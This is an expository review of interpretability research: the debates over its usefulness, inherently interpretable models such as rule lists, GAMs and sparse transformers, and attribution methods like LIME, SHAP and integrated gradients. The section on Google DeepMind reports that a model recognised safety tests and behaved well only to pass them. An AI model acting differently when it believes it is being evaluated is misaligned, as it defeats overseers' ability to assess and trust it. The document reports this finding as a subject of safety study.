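- Test the explanation with its intended users in the setting where they would use it, or use a substitute that has been shown to predict the result.

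They concede that no single paper may meet all five, but say that earlier work has met each of them separately.

The advice suits banks and hospitals that have to explain their decisions, but it is less suited to much of the work the researchers surveyed. They exempt research on a model's internals that aims mainly at scientific understanding, yet some of the work on mechanistic interpretability and sparse autoencoders among their 617 papers has that aim. A low rate of user studies is a problem among papers that promise to help doctors, but not among papers that try to work out how a network adds numbers. Without knowing how many papers are in each group, we can't tell how far the 11% falls short of what it should be.

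Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that foundations need not be theorems about existing methods and can include goals and tests for future ones. This is their reply to people who think existing methods are too flawed to build foundations on and would rather discard them and explore. They also argue, against those who expect faster returns from trying things out, that a small set of sound principles would save more effort in the long run.

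A harder objection is that deep learning engineers found methods that worked long before anyone could explain why, so definitions of explanation may also emerge from practice. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning had a clear signal of progress, because accuracy on shared tests kept improving, while explainability has none. This is a good reply, but it implies that the main problem is the missing signal, and a formal definition is only one way to supply it. Researchers could also agree on practical tasks that a good explanation should make easier, and compare methods on those.

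### Influence on the rest of language research

Interpretability researchers often hear that their work changes nothing. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, says they are used to responses ranging "from skepticism to dismissal". Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *From Insights to Actions*, tested the complaint for research on language. They collected papers from two leading language conferences, ACL and EMNLP, between 2018 and 2023, along with every paper that these cited or that cited them. They sorted the resulting 185,384 papers by topic, using submission records and a trained classifier. They also surveyed 138 people, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability.

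Work on interpretability and analysis was well cited, mostly by papers on other topics. In a survey, 60% of respondents outside the field said that it gave them research ideas. Most respondents thought that progress in language research over the previous five years would have been slower without it, but not impossible. Interpretability researchers rated its effect lower than others did, perhaps because they know its weaknesses better or because outsiders see only its best papers.

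Interpretability research had less influence on the most-cited papers on other topics. Of the top 50, 28 were not heavily influenced by any interpretability paper, according to labels from the search engine Semantic Scholar. Nearly a third of survey respondents considered interpretability unimportant for engineering large language models, while 72% thought it very important for work on bias.

Mosbach and colleagues use a broad definition that covers any paper aiming at a deeper understanding of language systems, including studies of their limitations. This makes the results look better for interpretability than they otherwise might. One of their examples of practical influence is that people who develop methods for reducing bias cite datasets that measure stereotypes. Such datasets can be useful without explaining how a model produces an answer. The results therefore show that analysis influences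 language research, but not how much of that influence comes from explanations.

When the researchers asked what was missing, a quarter of the answers mentioned a unified understanding. Practical usefulness and ways to improve models were the next most common answers. A tenth mentioned the lack of agreement on reliable methods. Some respondents, including one who wrote "It's cool! That's enough for me," rejected the premise that interpretability has to be useful.

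### Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the aim of full understanding

The same disagreement over usefulness divided researchers in mechanistic interpretability around NeurIPS 2025. Many had hoped to reverse-engineer networks by recovering the complete algorithm each one carries out. Wiblin interviewed Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind in September 2025 and reported that Nanda now thought the most ambitious version of this project was probably dead. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), published just before the conference, Nanda's team announced that it had given up the goal of near-complete reverse-engineering.

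The team was disappointed with its own and others' progress. It now starts from a practical problem in making advanced AI safe and chooses a "proxy task", a test on current models that should indicate progress on the problem. It then tries the simplest methods first. Its main example comes from Anthropic, whose model Claude Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved in certain safety tests. The model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a pattern in its internal activity associated with being tested, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. They derived the pattern from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

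The team had come to distrust abstract measures of progress through its own work on sparse autoencoders. For much of 2024 it tried to improve how accurately they reconstructed a model's activity with few active features. The numbers improved, but nobody knew what level of error would be good enough. The team learned more by testing a prediction that classifiers built on these features would perform better on unfamiliar data. The prediction turned out to be mostly false. The team still considers sparse autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

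Leo Gao, OpenAI's head of interpretability according to NBC News' *At AI’s biggest gathering, its inner workings remain a mystery*, took the opposite side the same week. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025) argues for trying "to fully understand how neural networks work", though he adds that this is his personal opinion and not necessarily his team's. He expects future AI to differ greatly from current models, so a fix that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning. Someone who understands the mechanism has a better chance of foreseeing the failure.

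Gao also argues that the success of ambitious work can be measured. Researchers can, for example, replace a network's internal activity with what their explanation predicts and see whether the network still performs as well. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests of this kind, so researchers use weaker tests and try to make them stricter. As evidence of progress, he compares the sizes of circuits, the groups of components that produce a particular behaviour. A well-known circuit from 2022 contained more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, whereas his team can explain behaviours of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. However, his team trained new models to have simple circuits, and he can only guess that the technique will extend to existing models.

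The two sides disagree less than the titles of their essays suggest. Nanda's team calls full reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and does not ask everyone to stop. Gao agrees that research needs measurable feedback, but they differ over what should count as feedback. Nanda's team would judge even ambitious work by its results on practical tasks, while Gao would accept a more rigorous explanation of a small model with no practical use.

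Readers objected to both positions. One replied to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would be good for, so demanding results within ten years might rule out the most important discoveries. Another replied to Gao that no person could hold all the detail of a large network in mind, and that if the aim is only to answer particular questions more reliably, it is hard to see how Gao's approach differs from the pragmatic one. Adam Gleave, co-founder of the research organisation FAR.AI, told NBC News that he suspects large networks have no simple explanation.

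Work in both directions continued in 2026. Later posts linking to Gao's essay include a January post on uninterpreted models with fewer than 1,500 parameters and a June retrospective of a workshop on statistical physics for ambitious interpretability. Also in January, *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026), from the University of Oxford, proposed that a user such as a family doctor might question and edit a model in ordinary language, but warned that a model's own account of its reasoning is unreliable and needs checking against its internals. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), AI companies were still testing models in September much as one would test a person, by setting a task and watching what happens, while Anthropic's interpretability team still aimed to understand "how large language models work internally".

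## Models designed to be interpretable, and what they cost in accuracy

Restrictions that make a model interpretable, such as a limit on its number of rules, could exclude the most accurate model. When the data consist of meaningful facts, such as age or blood pressure, the loss of accuracy is often too small to detect. The loss is large for language. OpenAI's most interpretable language models need at least a hundred times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability.

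### Rule lists and decision trees

The inputs to a rule list are yes-or-no facts, such as whether a defendant is under 21. Training chooses the conditions, their order and the prediction attached to each. A person reads the list from the top and stops at the first condition that applies. In a decision tree the questions branch, and the reader follows one path down to a leaf, which holds the prediction. Any rule list can be converted into a decision tree, and vice versa.

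Older training algorithms add one condition at a time, taking whichever helps most at that step. Rudin complains that these greedy methods might use 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate. She and her co-authors Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, search for the best list as a whole. Their algorithm, CORELS, minimises this quantity:

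error + λ × number of rules

The error is the fraction of training examples that the list misclassifies, and λ is the penalty for each rule. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be worth including. For a tree, the penalty can apply to each leaf instead.

CORELS can't check every list. In the rearrest data described below, it had about 122 conditions, and there are roughly 25 billion ways to choose and order five of them. So it builds lists one rule at a time and calculates a minimum score for each unfinished list, which is the mistakes its rules already make plus the penalty for those rules. Later rules can't undo the mistakes, because the first matching rule decides each case. If the minimum is no better than the score of the best complete list so far, CORELS discards every list that starts the same way. When it has nothing left to check,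 it has proved that no other list built from those conditions would score better on the training data. Angelino and colleagues report that this usually takes about ten minutes.

### A rule list that predicts rearrest

Angelino and colleagues tried CORELS on records of 6,907 people in Broward County, Florida, who received a COMPAS score before trial in 2013 or 2014. The task was to predict who would be charged with a new crime within two years. They set λ at 0.005, so each rule had to correct about 31 cases in a training set of 6,217. One of the resulting lists reads:

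1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
4. Otherwise, predict no new charge.

In ten rounds of testing on people left out of training, the lists were right 66.5% of the time on average. COMPAS was right 66.0% of the time, if a medium or high score counts as predicting a new charge. Eight other algorithms, some far more complex, did not differ significantly from the lists in accuracy. But none of these models is very accurate. Since 46% of the people were charged again, predicting "no" for everybody would have been right 54% of the time.

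The rule list is also harder to miscalculate because it needs only age, sex and number of prior offences. COMPAS requires answers to more than 130 questions, and if each answer has an independent 1% chance of being mistyped, nearly three-quarters of questionnaires will contain an error.

Anyone who reads the list can find reasons to object to it. It predicts a new charge for a 19-year-old man with no record, but not for a 19-year-old woman with no record. It also predicts one for someone with three prior offences at 23, but not at 24. The list does not use race, which CORELS left out even when the researchers made it available. Yet both the lists and COMPAS wrongly flagged black defendants much more often than white ones. Angelino and colleagues suggest this is because the black defendants in the data tended to be younger and had longer records, averaging 4.4 crimes compared with 2.6 for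 white defendants. A readable model can still treat groups unequally, but its critics can see which facts produce the difference and argue about whether those facts should count.

### Generalized additive models

Rules cut continuous quantities such as age into bands, which wastes information. A generalized additive model, or GAM, takes the quantity itself and learns a curve for it. To make a prediction, the model reads one value off each curve and adds them up. For a yes-or-no outcome the formula is:

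score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the inputs, f₁ to fₙ are the learned curves and β₀ is a constant that sets the average risk. The score is the logarithm of the odds, and 1/(1 + e^(−score)) converts it to a probability. A score of 0 means a probability of 50%, and a score of −2.2 means about 10%. To read the model, a person finds each input's value on the horizontal axis of its graph and sees how far the curve raises or lowers the score.

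If every curve is a straight line, the GAM is an ordinary linear model. A scoring system is simpler still, because it uses only a few whole-number points that a person can add up in their head. Rudin's example uses five items to predict arrest within three years of release. One item adds a point for having at least two prior arrests, and another subtracts a point for being 40 or older. A total of 1 means a 50% risk.

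A plain GAM can't represent an input whose effect depends on another input. Researchers can add terms for selected pairs of inputs, such as age and cancer, and draw each term as a heat map. The model still can't represent interactions among three or more inputs.

### The pneumonia model

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) used a GAM with pairs to revisit a problem from the mid-1990s. A research project had tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Neural networks gave the best predictions, but a separate rule-learning system produced a rule that asthma lowered the risk, the pattern that Lipton traced to more aggressive treatment. The project's researchers could have corrected the networks for asthma, but they didn't know what else the networks had learned, so they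 refused to use them on patients and chose logistic regression, a linear model for probabilities, instead.

The 2015 model used records of 14,199 patients, with 46 facts about each. It had 56 terms, one for each fact and ten for pairs of facts, and again showed asthma lowering the risk. The records list asthma only as present or absent, so its graph has just two values. Other graphs revealed problems that researchers had missed in the 1990s. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to protect patients, perhaps because those patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care. Caruana and colleagues investigated an odd shape in the heart rate graph and found no recorded values between 40 and 120. Whoever prepared the data had apparently entered normal heart rates as zero.

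A doctor can also follow the arithmetic for one patient. The average risk of death is about 10%, which corresponds to a score of −2.2. A fever above 41.5°C adds roughly one point, which raises the risk to 23%. Being 86 years old adds another 0.35, which raises it to 30% if the patient's other values don't change the score.

An expert can repair the asthma term by setting it to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. The records don't show how large that increase should be, because they mostly cover asthma patients who got intensive care. Caruana (2022) later pointed out in a talk that the unrepaired model is right for an insurer, who wants to predict deaths under existing care, but not for a doctor deciding who should get that care.

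The researchers compared accuracy on this problem and on a much larger one, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who had the outcome than to a random patient who did not. A random forest averages many decision trees, and boosting adds up many small models, each correcting the errors of the previous ones.

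| Model | Pneumonia deaths (AUC) | Return to hospital (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| GAM | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GAM with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosting (LogitBoost) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The GAM with pairs was best on the first problem and practically tied for best on the second. The table doesn't include a neural network, but the 1990s networks had outperformed logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same pneumonia data, so they were probably about as accurate as the GAM.

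The hospital readmission model is much harder to read because it has more than 4,000 terms, so Caruana and colleagues examine only the few that most raise a given patient's risk. In Lipton's terms, this model is decomposable but not simulatable. Even a graph that accurately shows what a model learned can mislead readers about the world. The pneumonia model's predicted risk jumps at ages 67 and 86, for example, and the researchers could not tell whether the cause was retirement, doctors treating older patients differently, or quirks of the sample.

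### Prototype networks

A rule can refer to the named inputs in a table, but a rule about the brightness of one pixel in a photograph would mean nothing to a reader. Rudin describes a different design for images, which her group presented at NeurIPS in 2019. The network compares parts of a bird photograph with prototypes, which are parts of training images that it has selected as typical of each species. It then adds up the weighted matches for each species and chooses the one with the highest total. A reader sees the matched parts side by side. In one example, the network identified a clay-coloured sparrow by matching its head, throat and feathers to those of sparrows in the training set.

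These matches are part of the network's calculation, not an explanation constructed afterwards. According to Rudin, such networks have been about as accurate as the black boxes her colleagues built them from, although they are harder to train. But an ordinary deep network still determines what counts as similar, so a reader can see that it matched two throats but not whether it did so because of their colour, their texture or the blurred leaves behind them.

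### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model explains its predictions with named concepts, whereas a prototype network uses images. To grade arthritis from a knee X-ray, for example, the first part of the model, a deep network, estimates a short list of concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint. The second part, often a linear model, receives only those estimates and predicts the grade. Training is expensive because it usually requires experts to label the concepts in each image as well as the grade.

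The reader sees which concepts the model found and how much weight each carries. A doctor can also correct a concept's value. If the model gives bone spurs a value of 0.9 and the doctor sees none, she can change the value to 0 and the second part will recalculate the grade. She couldn't do this with an ordinary network, which has no single value for bone spurs. As with prototypes, though, the step from the image to the concepts is still a black box.

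The named values may also carry information that their names do not describe, a problem known as concept leakage. This can happen because the values are usually numbers between 0 and 1. For example, the network might give 0.8 to bone spurs in X-rays from one hospital and 0.9 to those from a second hospital, where patients tend to be sicker. Both values mean "yes", so the network appears to recognise bone spurs perfectly. But the second part can use the difference to give higher grades to patients at the second hospital. If engineers train both parts together to predict the grade, training will favour any such signal that reduces the error.

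The bone spur then appears as the explanation, even though the decision depended partly on the hospital. Leakage also makes manual corrections less reliable. A doctor who confirms the spur and changes 0.8 to 1 erases the hidden signal about the hospital or makes it misleading, so a correct intervention could produce a less accurate grade.

Engineers can block this leakage by passing on only "yes" or "no" for each concept, but that also removes real uncertainty about unclear images. If the list of concepts leaves out something relevant, blocking the leakage will also lower accuracy. Some of a leaky model's accuracy therefore comes from information outside the listed concepts, which makes the model less interpretable than its design suggests. Comparing its accuracy with a black box's means little unless someone has tested for leakage. One test is to retrain the second part of the model on the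 experts' true labels. If it predicts the grade better from the network's estimates than from those labels, the estimates must contain information beyond the concepts.

### Rudin's case against the trade-off

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretability necessarily reduces accuracy. She discusses a well-known diagram from DARPA, the US military research agency, in which accuracy falls smoothly as models become easier to explain. The diagram has no units and is not based on data. She also thinks it is unfair to judge interpretable models by comparing a decision tree algorithm from 1984 with a neural network from 2018.

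Rudin's main argument is that an analyst who can read a model may notice an error in the data, fix it and train a better model. Most comparisons miss this because they train several algorithms on one fixed dataset. Rudin saw the effect when she helped predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while understanding the results and reprocessing the data brought significant improvements. The heart-rate graph in the pneumonia model revealed a similar problem, though Caruana and colleagues do not report that fixing it improved their predictions.

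She also cites a 2018 credit-scoring competition in which FICO asked entrants to build a black-box model and then explain it. Her team instead submitted an additive model that anyone could read, and found no difference in performance between interpretable models and black boxes on FICO's data.

Rudin sees other reasons to avoid black boxes in high-stakes decisions, besides her view that explanations of them must be partly wrong. A judge has to combine a risk score with facts that the model lacks. The COMPAS score does not account for how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. If they could read the model, they would see what to add. She proposes that governments forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions where an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate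 interpretable models are on the same task.

Rudin admits that interpretable models cost more to build, because they require expert time and hard computation, and that companies may profit less from a formula everyone can see. Her claim that she has never found a high-stakes problem that needed a black box is based on her own experience, mostly in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance. But her proposals don't depend on that claim. Her proposed ban on black boxes can't reduce accuracy, because it applies only where someone has found an equally accurate interpretable model. The reporting rule would produce the evidence needed to settle the dispute case by case.

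### Why an accurate simple model may exist

Rudin offers a technical reason to expect interpretable models to do well. For any dataset, many different models may predict almost equally well. The Rashomon set contains all of them. Its name comes from Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. If L(f) is the loss of model f, meaning how badly it predicts, and L* is the lowest loss of any model under consideration, the Rashomon set for a margin ε contains every model with:

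L(f) ≤ L* + ε

For example, if the lowest possible error on the rearrest data is 33%, a margin of two percentage points includes both the rule lists (33.5% error) and COMPAS (34%).

Rudin argues that a large Rashomon set probably contains a simple model. Finite data often can't distinguish between models that make rather different predictions. If the set is large and varied, it likely includes a model that a simpler one can approximate, and the simpler one may then be accurate enough to belong to the set too. This is easier to see with noisy data, such as the rearrest data, where people with identical recorded facts had different outcomes, so every model must get some of them wrong. Once a model has captured the few strong patterns, there is little left for a more complex model to fit.

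This argument is about likelihood, and Rudin herself presents it as a theory that may fail. A Rashomon set could contain millions of neural networks and no readable model. Very different algorithms often reach similar accuracy, which suggests indirectly that large Rashomon sets are common. There is less reason to expect a simple model among the best for a task with little noise and many interacting inputs, such as predicting the next word of a computer program.

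A large Rashomon set also makes it harder to learn about the world by reading one model, because another equally accurate model may contradict even a correct reading of it. When Angelino and colleagues trained CORELS on different subsets of the same data, some of the rule lists had an extra rule for people aged 23 to 25. GAMs can differ more. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) found that different training algorithms could produce contradictory models with equal accuracy. GAMs that used only a few inputs sometimes missed patterns in the data and were unfair to rare groups.

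Rudin considers the variety of accurate models useful because experts can choose the one that makes most sense to them. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) studies which of several similarly accurate GAMs best suits a particular user. But a bank could also publish whichever accurate model looks least objectionable, so someone reviewing the model should ask what the alternatives were.

### Recent comparisons on tabular data

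Most evidence about accuracy comes from tabular data, with one row per case and one column per fact. Deep networks have no general advantage on such data. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that GAMs remain competitive with deep networks, particularly on small datasets, and that boosted trees generally beat deep networks. Boosted trees, which add up the outputs of hundreds of trees, are thus the toughest common competitor for an interpretable model. The paper counts them as more interpretable than deep networks, whereas Caruana and colleagues list them among the unintelligible models.

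In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared interpretable models on 216 real datasets, using more than 700,000 training runs. They believe it is the largest such comparison so far. On the 137 datasets where the task was to predict a number, the best approaches were the Explainable Boosting Machine, a modern kind of GAM, and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data. On the 79 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, no method was consistently ahead, and a dataset's properties did not predict which method would do best. The methods designed most strongly to keep models small took much longer to train.

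That study can help someone choose among interpretable models, but it can't show how their accuracy compares with that of black-box models, because the methods it lists include none. Billa and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of GAMs as strong evidence against a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy.

*XNNTab* (2025) includes the missing comparison. Its neural network for tabular data uses a sparse autoencoder to make its internal features readable. The network matched XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees, on two datasets and fell slightly below it on three. It also beat the older interpretable models on nearly every dataset, which implies that those models lost some accuracy. The developers tested their own method on a handful of datasets, so its small losses to XGBoost are more convincing than its wins over the older models.

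Black-box models for tabular data have improved. Tabular foundation models are large networks trained in advance on many tables, then applied to a new one with little or no further training. *TabTune* (2025), which describes a software library for such models, reports average accuracies of 85% to 88%, compared with 83% to 86% for boosted trees, and a typical gain of two to four percentage points. If independent tests confirm this, an interpretable model that only matches boosted trees will no longer match the best black box. A gain of two points would mean 200 more correct predictions in 10,000 loan applications, which a bank might well value more than an interpretable model.

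Researchers are also trying to make the new models interpretable. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) builds on kernel regression, which predicts the outcome of a case from those of similar past cases, so a doctor or lawyer could check the precedents. It also describes GAMformer, a pretrained network that produces the curves of a GAM for a new table in a single step. The result is an ordinary GAM, although the network that produces it is a black box.

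### Language models with few connections

Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, and she uses prototype networks to show that some interpretability is possible there without losing accuracy. This is harder in language models, because a concept bottleneck would have to express everything relevant to the next word through named concepts, and no short list could cover all the subjects people write about. If engineers added unnamed channels to carry the rest, the model could use those channels to bypass the concepts.

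In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI removed most of a transformer's connections to make it easier to interpret, rather than naming concepts in advance. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, normally has a nonzero weight on almost every connection, so each neuron affects many others. The team trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained.

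To test whether this made the models easier to understand, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. One task was to choose the right kind of quotation mark to close a piece of text in a program. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it while every other part of the network was held at its average activity. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models that predicted code equally well. When the researchers disabled the circuit and left everything else running, performance collapsed, so the model depended on it.

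The circuit for quotation marks has 12 components and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening mark, and another registers whether it is single or double. An attention head, which moves information between positions in the text, then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text, where the model produces the matching closing mark.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the lists are nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers therefore predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The complete model made that mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting an error that nobody had built into the tasks is much better evidence for the explanation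 than a plausible diagram.

The researchers studied only three circuits by hand, chose them because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. They measure interpretability mainly by circuit size, which they admit does not fully capture whether a person can understand the circuit. In more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several components that also did other work.

Sparse models require 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. At a fixed size, increasing sparsity makes a model's circuits smaller but its predictions worse. The researchers thus measured the trade-off between interpretability and accuracy that Rudin rejects for tabular data. Larger models did better on both, but the team has struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. It expects that sparse models will never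 be efficient enough to compete with the most capable systems, and hopes instead to build readable models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020.

The researchers also tried to use a sparse model to interpret a dense one. They trained the two together with "bridges" that translate activity in one into activity in the other. When they altered the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change for the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other type. A similar experiment with another task had a weaker effect, and the researchers call these results preliminary.

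*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights instead of circuits. In a dense model, one weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each, so it rarely has a single meaning. The study compared sparse models trained on code and on simple stories with dense models, including Pythia-70m, a small public language model. In the sparse models, but not the dense ones, a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights had individual explanations that passed the study's checks.

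## Explaining a black box from its inputs and outputs

People who can't inspect a model's internals can still vary its input and record how the output changes. Feature attribution methods such as LIME, Shapley values and integrated gradients use this evidence to explain individual decisions, as do counterfactual explanations. Different attribution methods often give conflicting results for the same decision, and a theorem shows that some of the most popular ones can't reliably answer questions people use them for.

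### A loan score with two conditions

Suppose a model gives loan applicants 10 points if they have a high income and no arrears (overdue payments), and 0 points otherwise. One applicant meets both conditions and scores 10. This rule makes a good test because it is simple enough to understand without a separate method, so a reader can compare each explanation with what the model does.

The variable x₁ is 1 for a high income and 0 for a low one, and x₂ is 1 for no arrears and 0 for arrears. The score f is 10 for the input (1, 1) and 0 for the other three inputs.

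### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, fits a simple model to the black box's behaviour near one input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work on any classifier. It has five steps:

1. Describe the input as a list of parts that a person can understand, such as the words of a text or patches of an image.
2. Make many altered copies, each with a random selection of parts removed.
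3. Run every copy through the black box and record the output.
4. Give each copy a weight that is larger the closer it is to the original.
5. Fit a linear model with only a few features to the weighted results, and report its coefficients.

The linear model g is the one that minimises:

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

The sum runs over the altered copies z. The weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D from the original input x grows, and σ controls how quickly. Ω penalises complexity, in practice by limiting the number of features.

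The loan example has only four possible versions of the input. Suppose LIME uses each once, giving the original a weight of 1, a copy that fails one condition a weight of w, and the copy that fails both a weight of w². The best linear model then has the same coefficient for both features, 10/(1 + w). If all versions count equally (w = 1), each coefficient is 5. If LIME concentrates on the closest copies (w = 0.1), each is about 9.1. Both fits are correct, and they differ only because of σ, which the user sets.

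A linear model also can't represent two conditions that count only in combination. If the altered copies are weighted equally, it gives the applicant 7.5 points instead of 10. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the black box is highly non-linear even near the input. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the altered copies and showing the result to the user. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that fitting the linear model introduces uncertainty, which users should not overlook.

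LIME can still expose serious faults in a model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell whether newsgroup messages were about Christianity or atheism, and it classified 94% of the test messages correctly. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The test messages had the same quirk, so measuring accuracy on them did not reveal the problem.

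### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. When they explain a model, the features are the players. The payoff is the difference between the output for the actual input and the output for a baseline, which is a reference input. The calculation starts at the baseline, switches the features one at a time to the applicant's values, and records how much each switch changes the output. Because the order can matter, it averages over all possible orders:

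φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here φᵢ is the attribution of feature i, and M is the number of features. The sum runs over every set S of the other features, and |S| is the size of S. The model outputs v(S) when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the baseline's. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

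The baseline here is someone with a low income and arrears. If income changes first, the score stays at 0, and removing the arrears then raises it to 10. If the arrears are removed first, the change in income adds the 10 points. Each feature therefore gets 5 points, its average over the two orders.

If the baseline is instead someone with a high income and arrears, changing the income does nothing because it is already high, so income gets 0 and arrears gets 10. In each result, the scores add up to the 10 points that separate the applicant from the baseline. The results differ because they compare her with different people, and the model does not determine which comparison is right.

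Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, the best-known application of Shapley values to machine learning. They noticed that LIME and several other methods all explain a prediction as a starting value plus one number per feature. They then proved that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions:

- **Local accuracy:** the starting value and the features' numbers add up to the model's output.
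- **Missingness:** a feature that is absent from the input gets 0.
- **Consistency:** if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its number does not fall.

LIME violates local accuracy in the loan example when it reproduces only 7.5 of the 10 points. Lundberg and Lee found the weights that restore local accuracy, and the method that uses them is called Kernel SHAP. A copy that keeps k of the M features gets a weight of (M − 1)/[C(M, k) × k × (M − k)], where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k features. The weight is infinite for the baseline and for the full input, so the linear model has to match both exactly. With the low-income baseline, it must give 0 points at (0, 0) and 10 at (1, 1), and the best fit to the other two copies then gives each feature 5 points.

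SHAP normally replaces the single baseline with an average over a dataset. Suppose half the bank's customers have high incomes, half have no arrears, and the two are unrelated. The average score is 2.5. Knowing one of the applicant's features raises it to 5, and knowing both raises it to 10. SHAP splits the total increase of 7.5 equally, so each feature gets 3.75.

The calculation becomes harder to interpret when features are related. Suppose the data also include a postcode, which the model ignores, and everyone in the applicant's postcode has a high income while nobody elsewhere does. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the expected output given the features in S, so knowing the postcode raises the expected score because it reveals the income. The postcode then gets 1.7 points, the same as income, and arrears gets 4.2. If the calculation instead treats the features as independent, a simplification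 that Lundberg and Lee allow, the postcode gets 0. The proof that Shapley values are unique doesn't determine which version to use, and a regulator looking for discrimination could reach opposite conclusions from the two.

Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computation, because the number of possible sets doubles with each added feature. Seven features have 128 possible sets, and 30 have over a billion. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) reviews faster approximations, some of which work only for particular kinds of model.

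### Integrated gradients

A gradient measures how fast a model's output changes as one feature increases slightly and the others stay fixed. It can miss a feature that matters. For example, if a loan applicant's score rises with income up to £50,000 and then levels off, the gradient for income is zero for an applicant who earns £80,000, even though she would not have got the loan with a low income.

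Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, avoid this by adding up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x. They call the method integrated gradients:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves from the baseline to the applicant. A computer approximates the integral by calculating the gradient at intervals along this line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to come within 5% of the integral. The attributions should add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the applicant and the baseline, a property called completeness. A user can check this sum to see whether there were enough steps.

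The line passes through inputs between 0 and 1, which the loan rule doesn't score. Suppose a neural network implements the rule by calculating 10 × x₁ × x₂. From the baseline (0, 0), the gradient for income rises steadily from 0 to 10 along the line, with an average of 5. The same holds for arrears, so the result matches the Shapley values. A network that calculates 10 × x₁ × x₂² also scores all four kinds of applicant correctly, but its integrated gradients are 3.3 for income and 6.7 for arrears. The attributions differ because the two networks give different scores to inputs that no real applicant could have, such as being partly in arrears.

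Sundararajan and colleagues give another case in which the two methods conflict. A function returns the smaller of two numbers, the input is (1, 3) and the baseline is (0, 0). Integrated gradients attributes the whole output to the first number, since raising the second makes no difference. Shapley values split the output equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective".

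*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan et al., 2017) justifies integrated gradients partly by axioms, such as giving equal attributions to features that play identical roles. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the paper's claim that only integrated gradients satisfies its axioms. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four new sets of axioms, each of which only integrated gradients satisfies within a class of methods.

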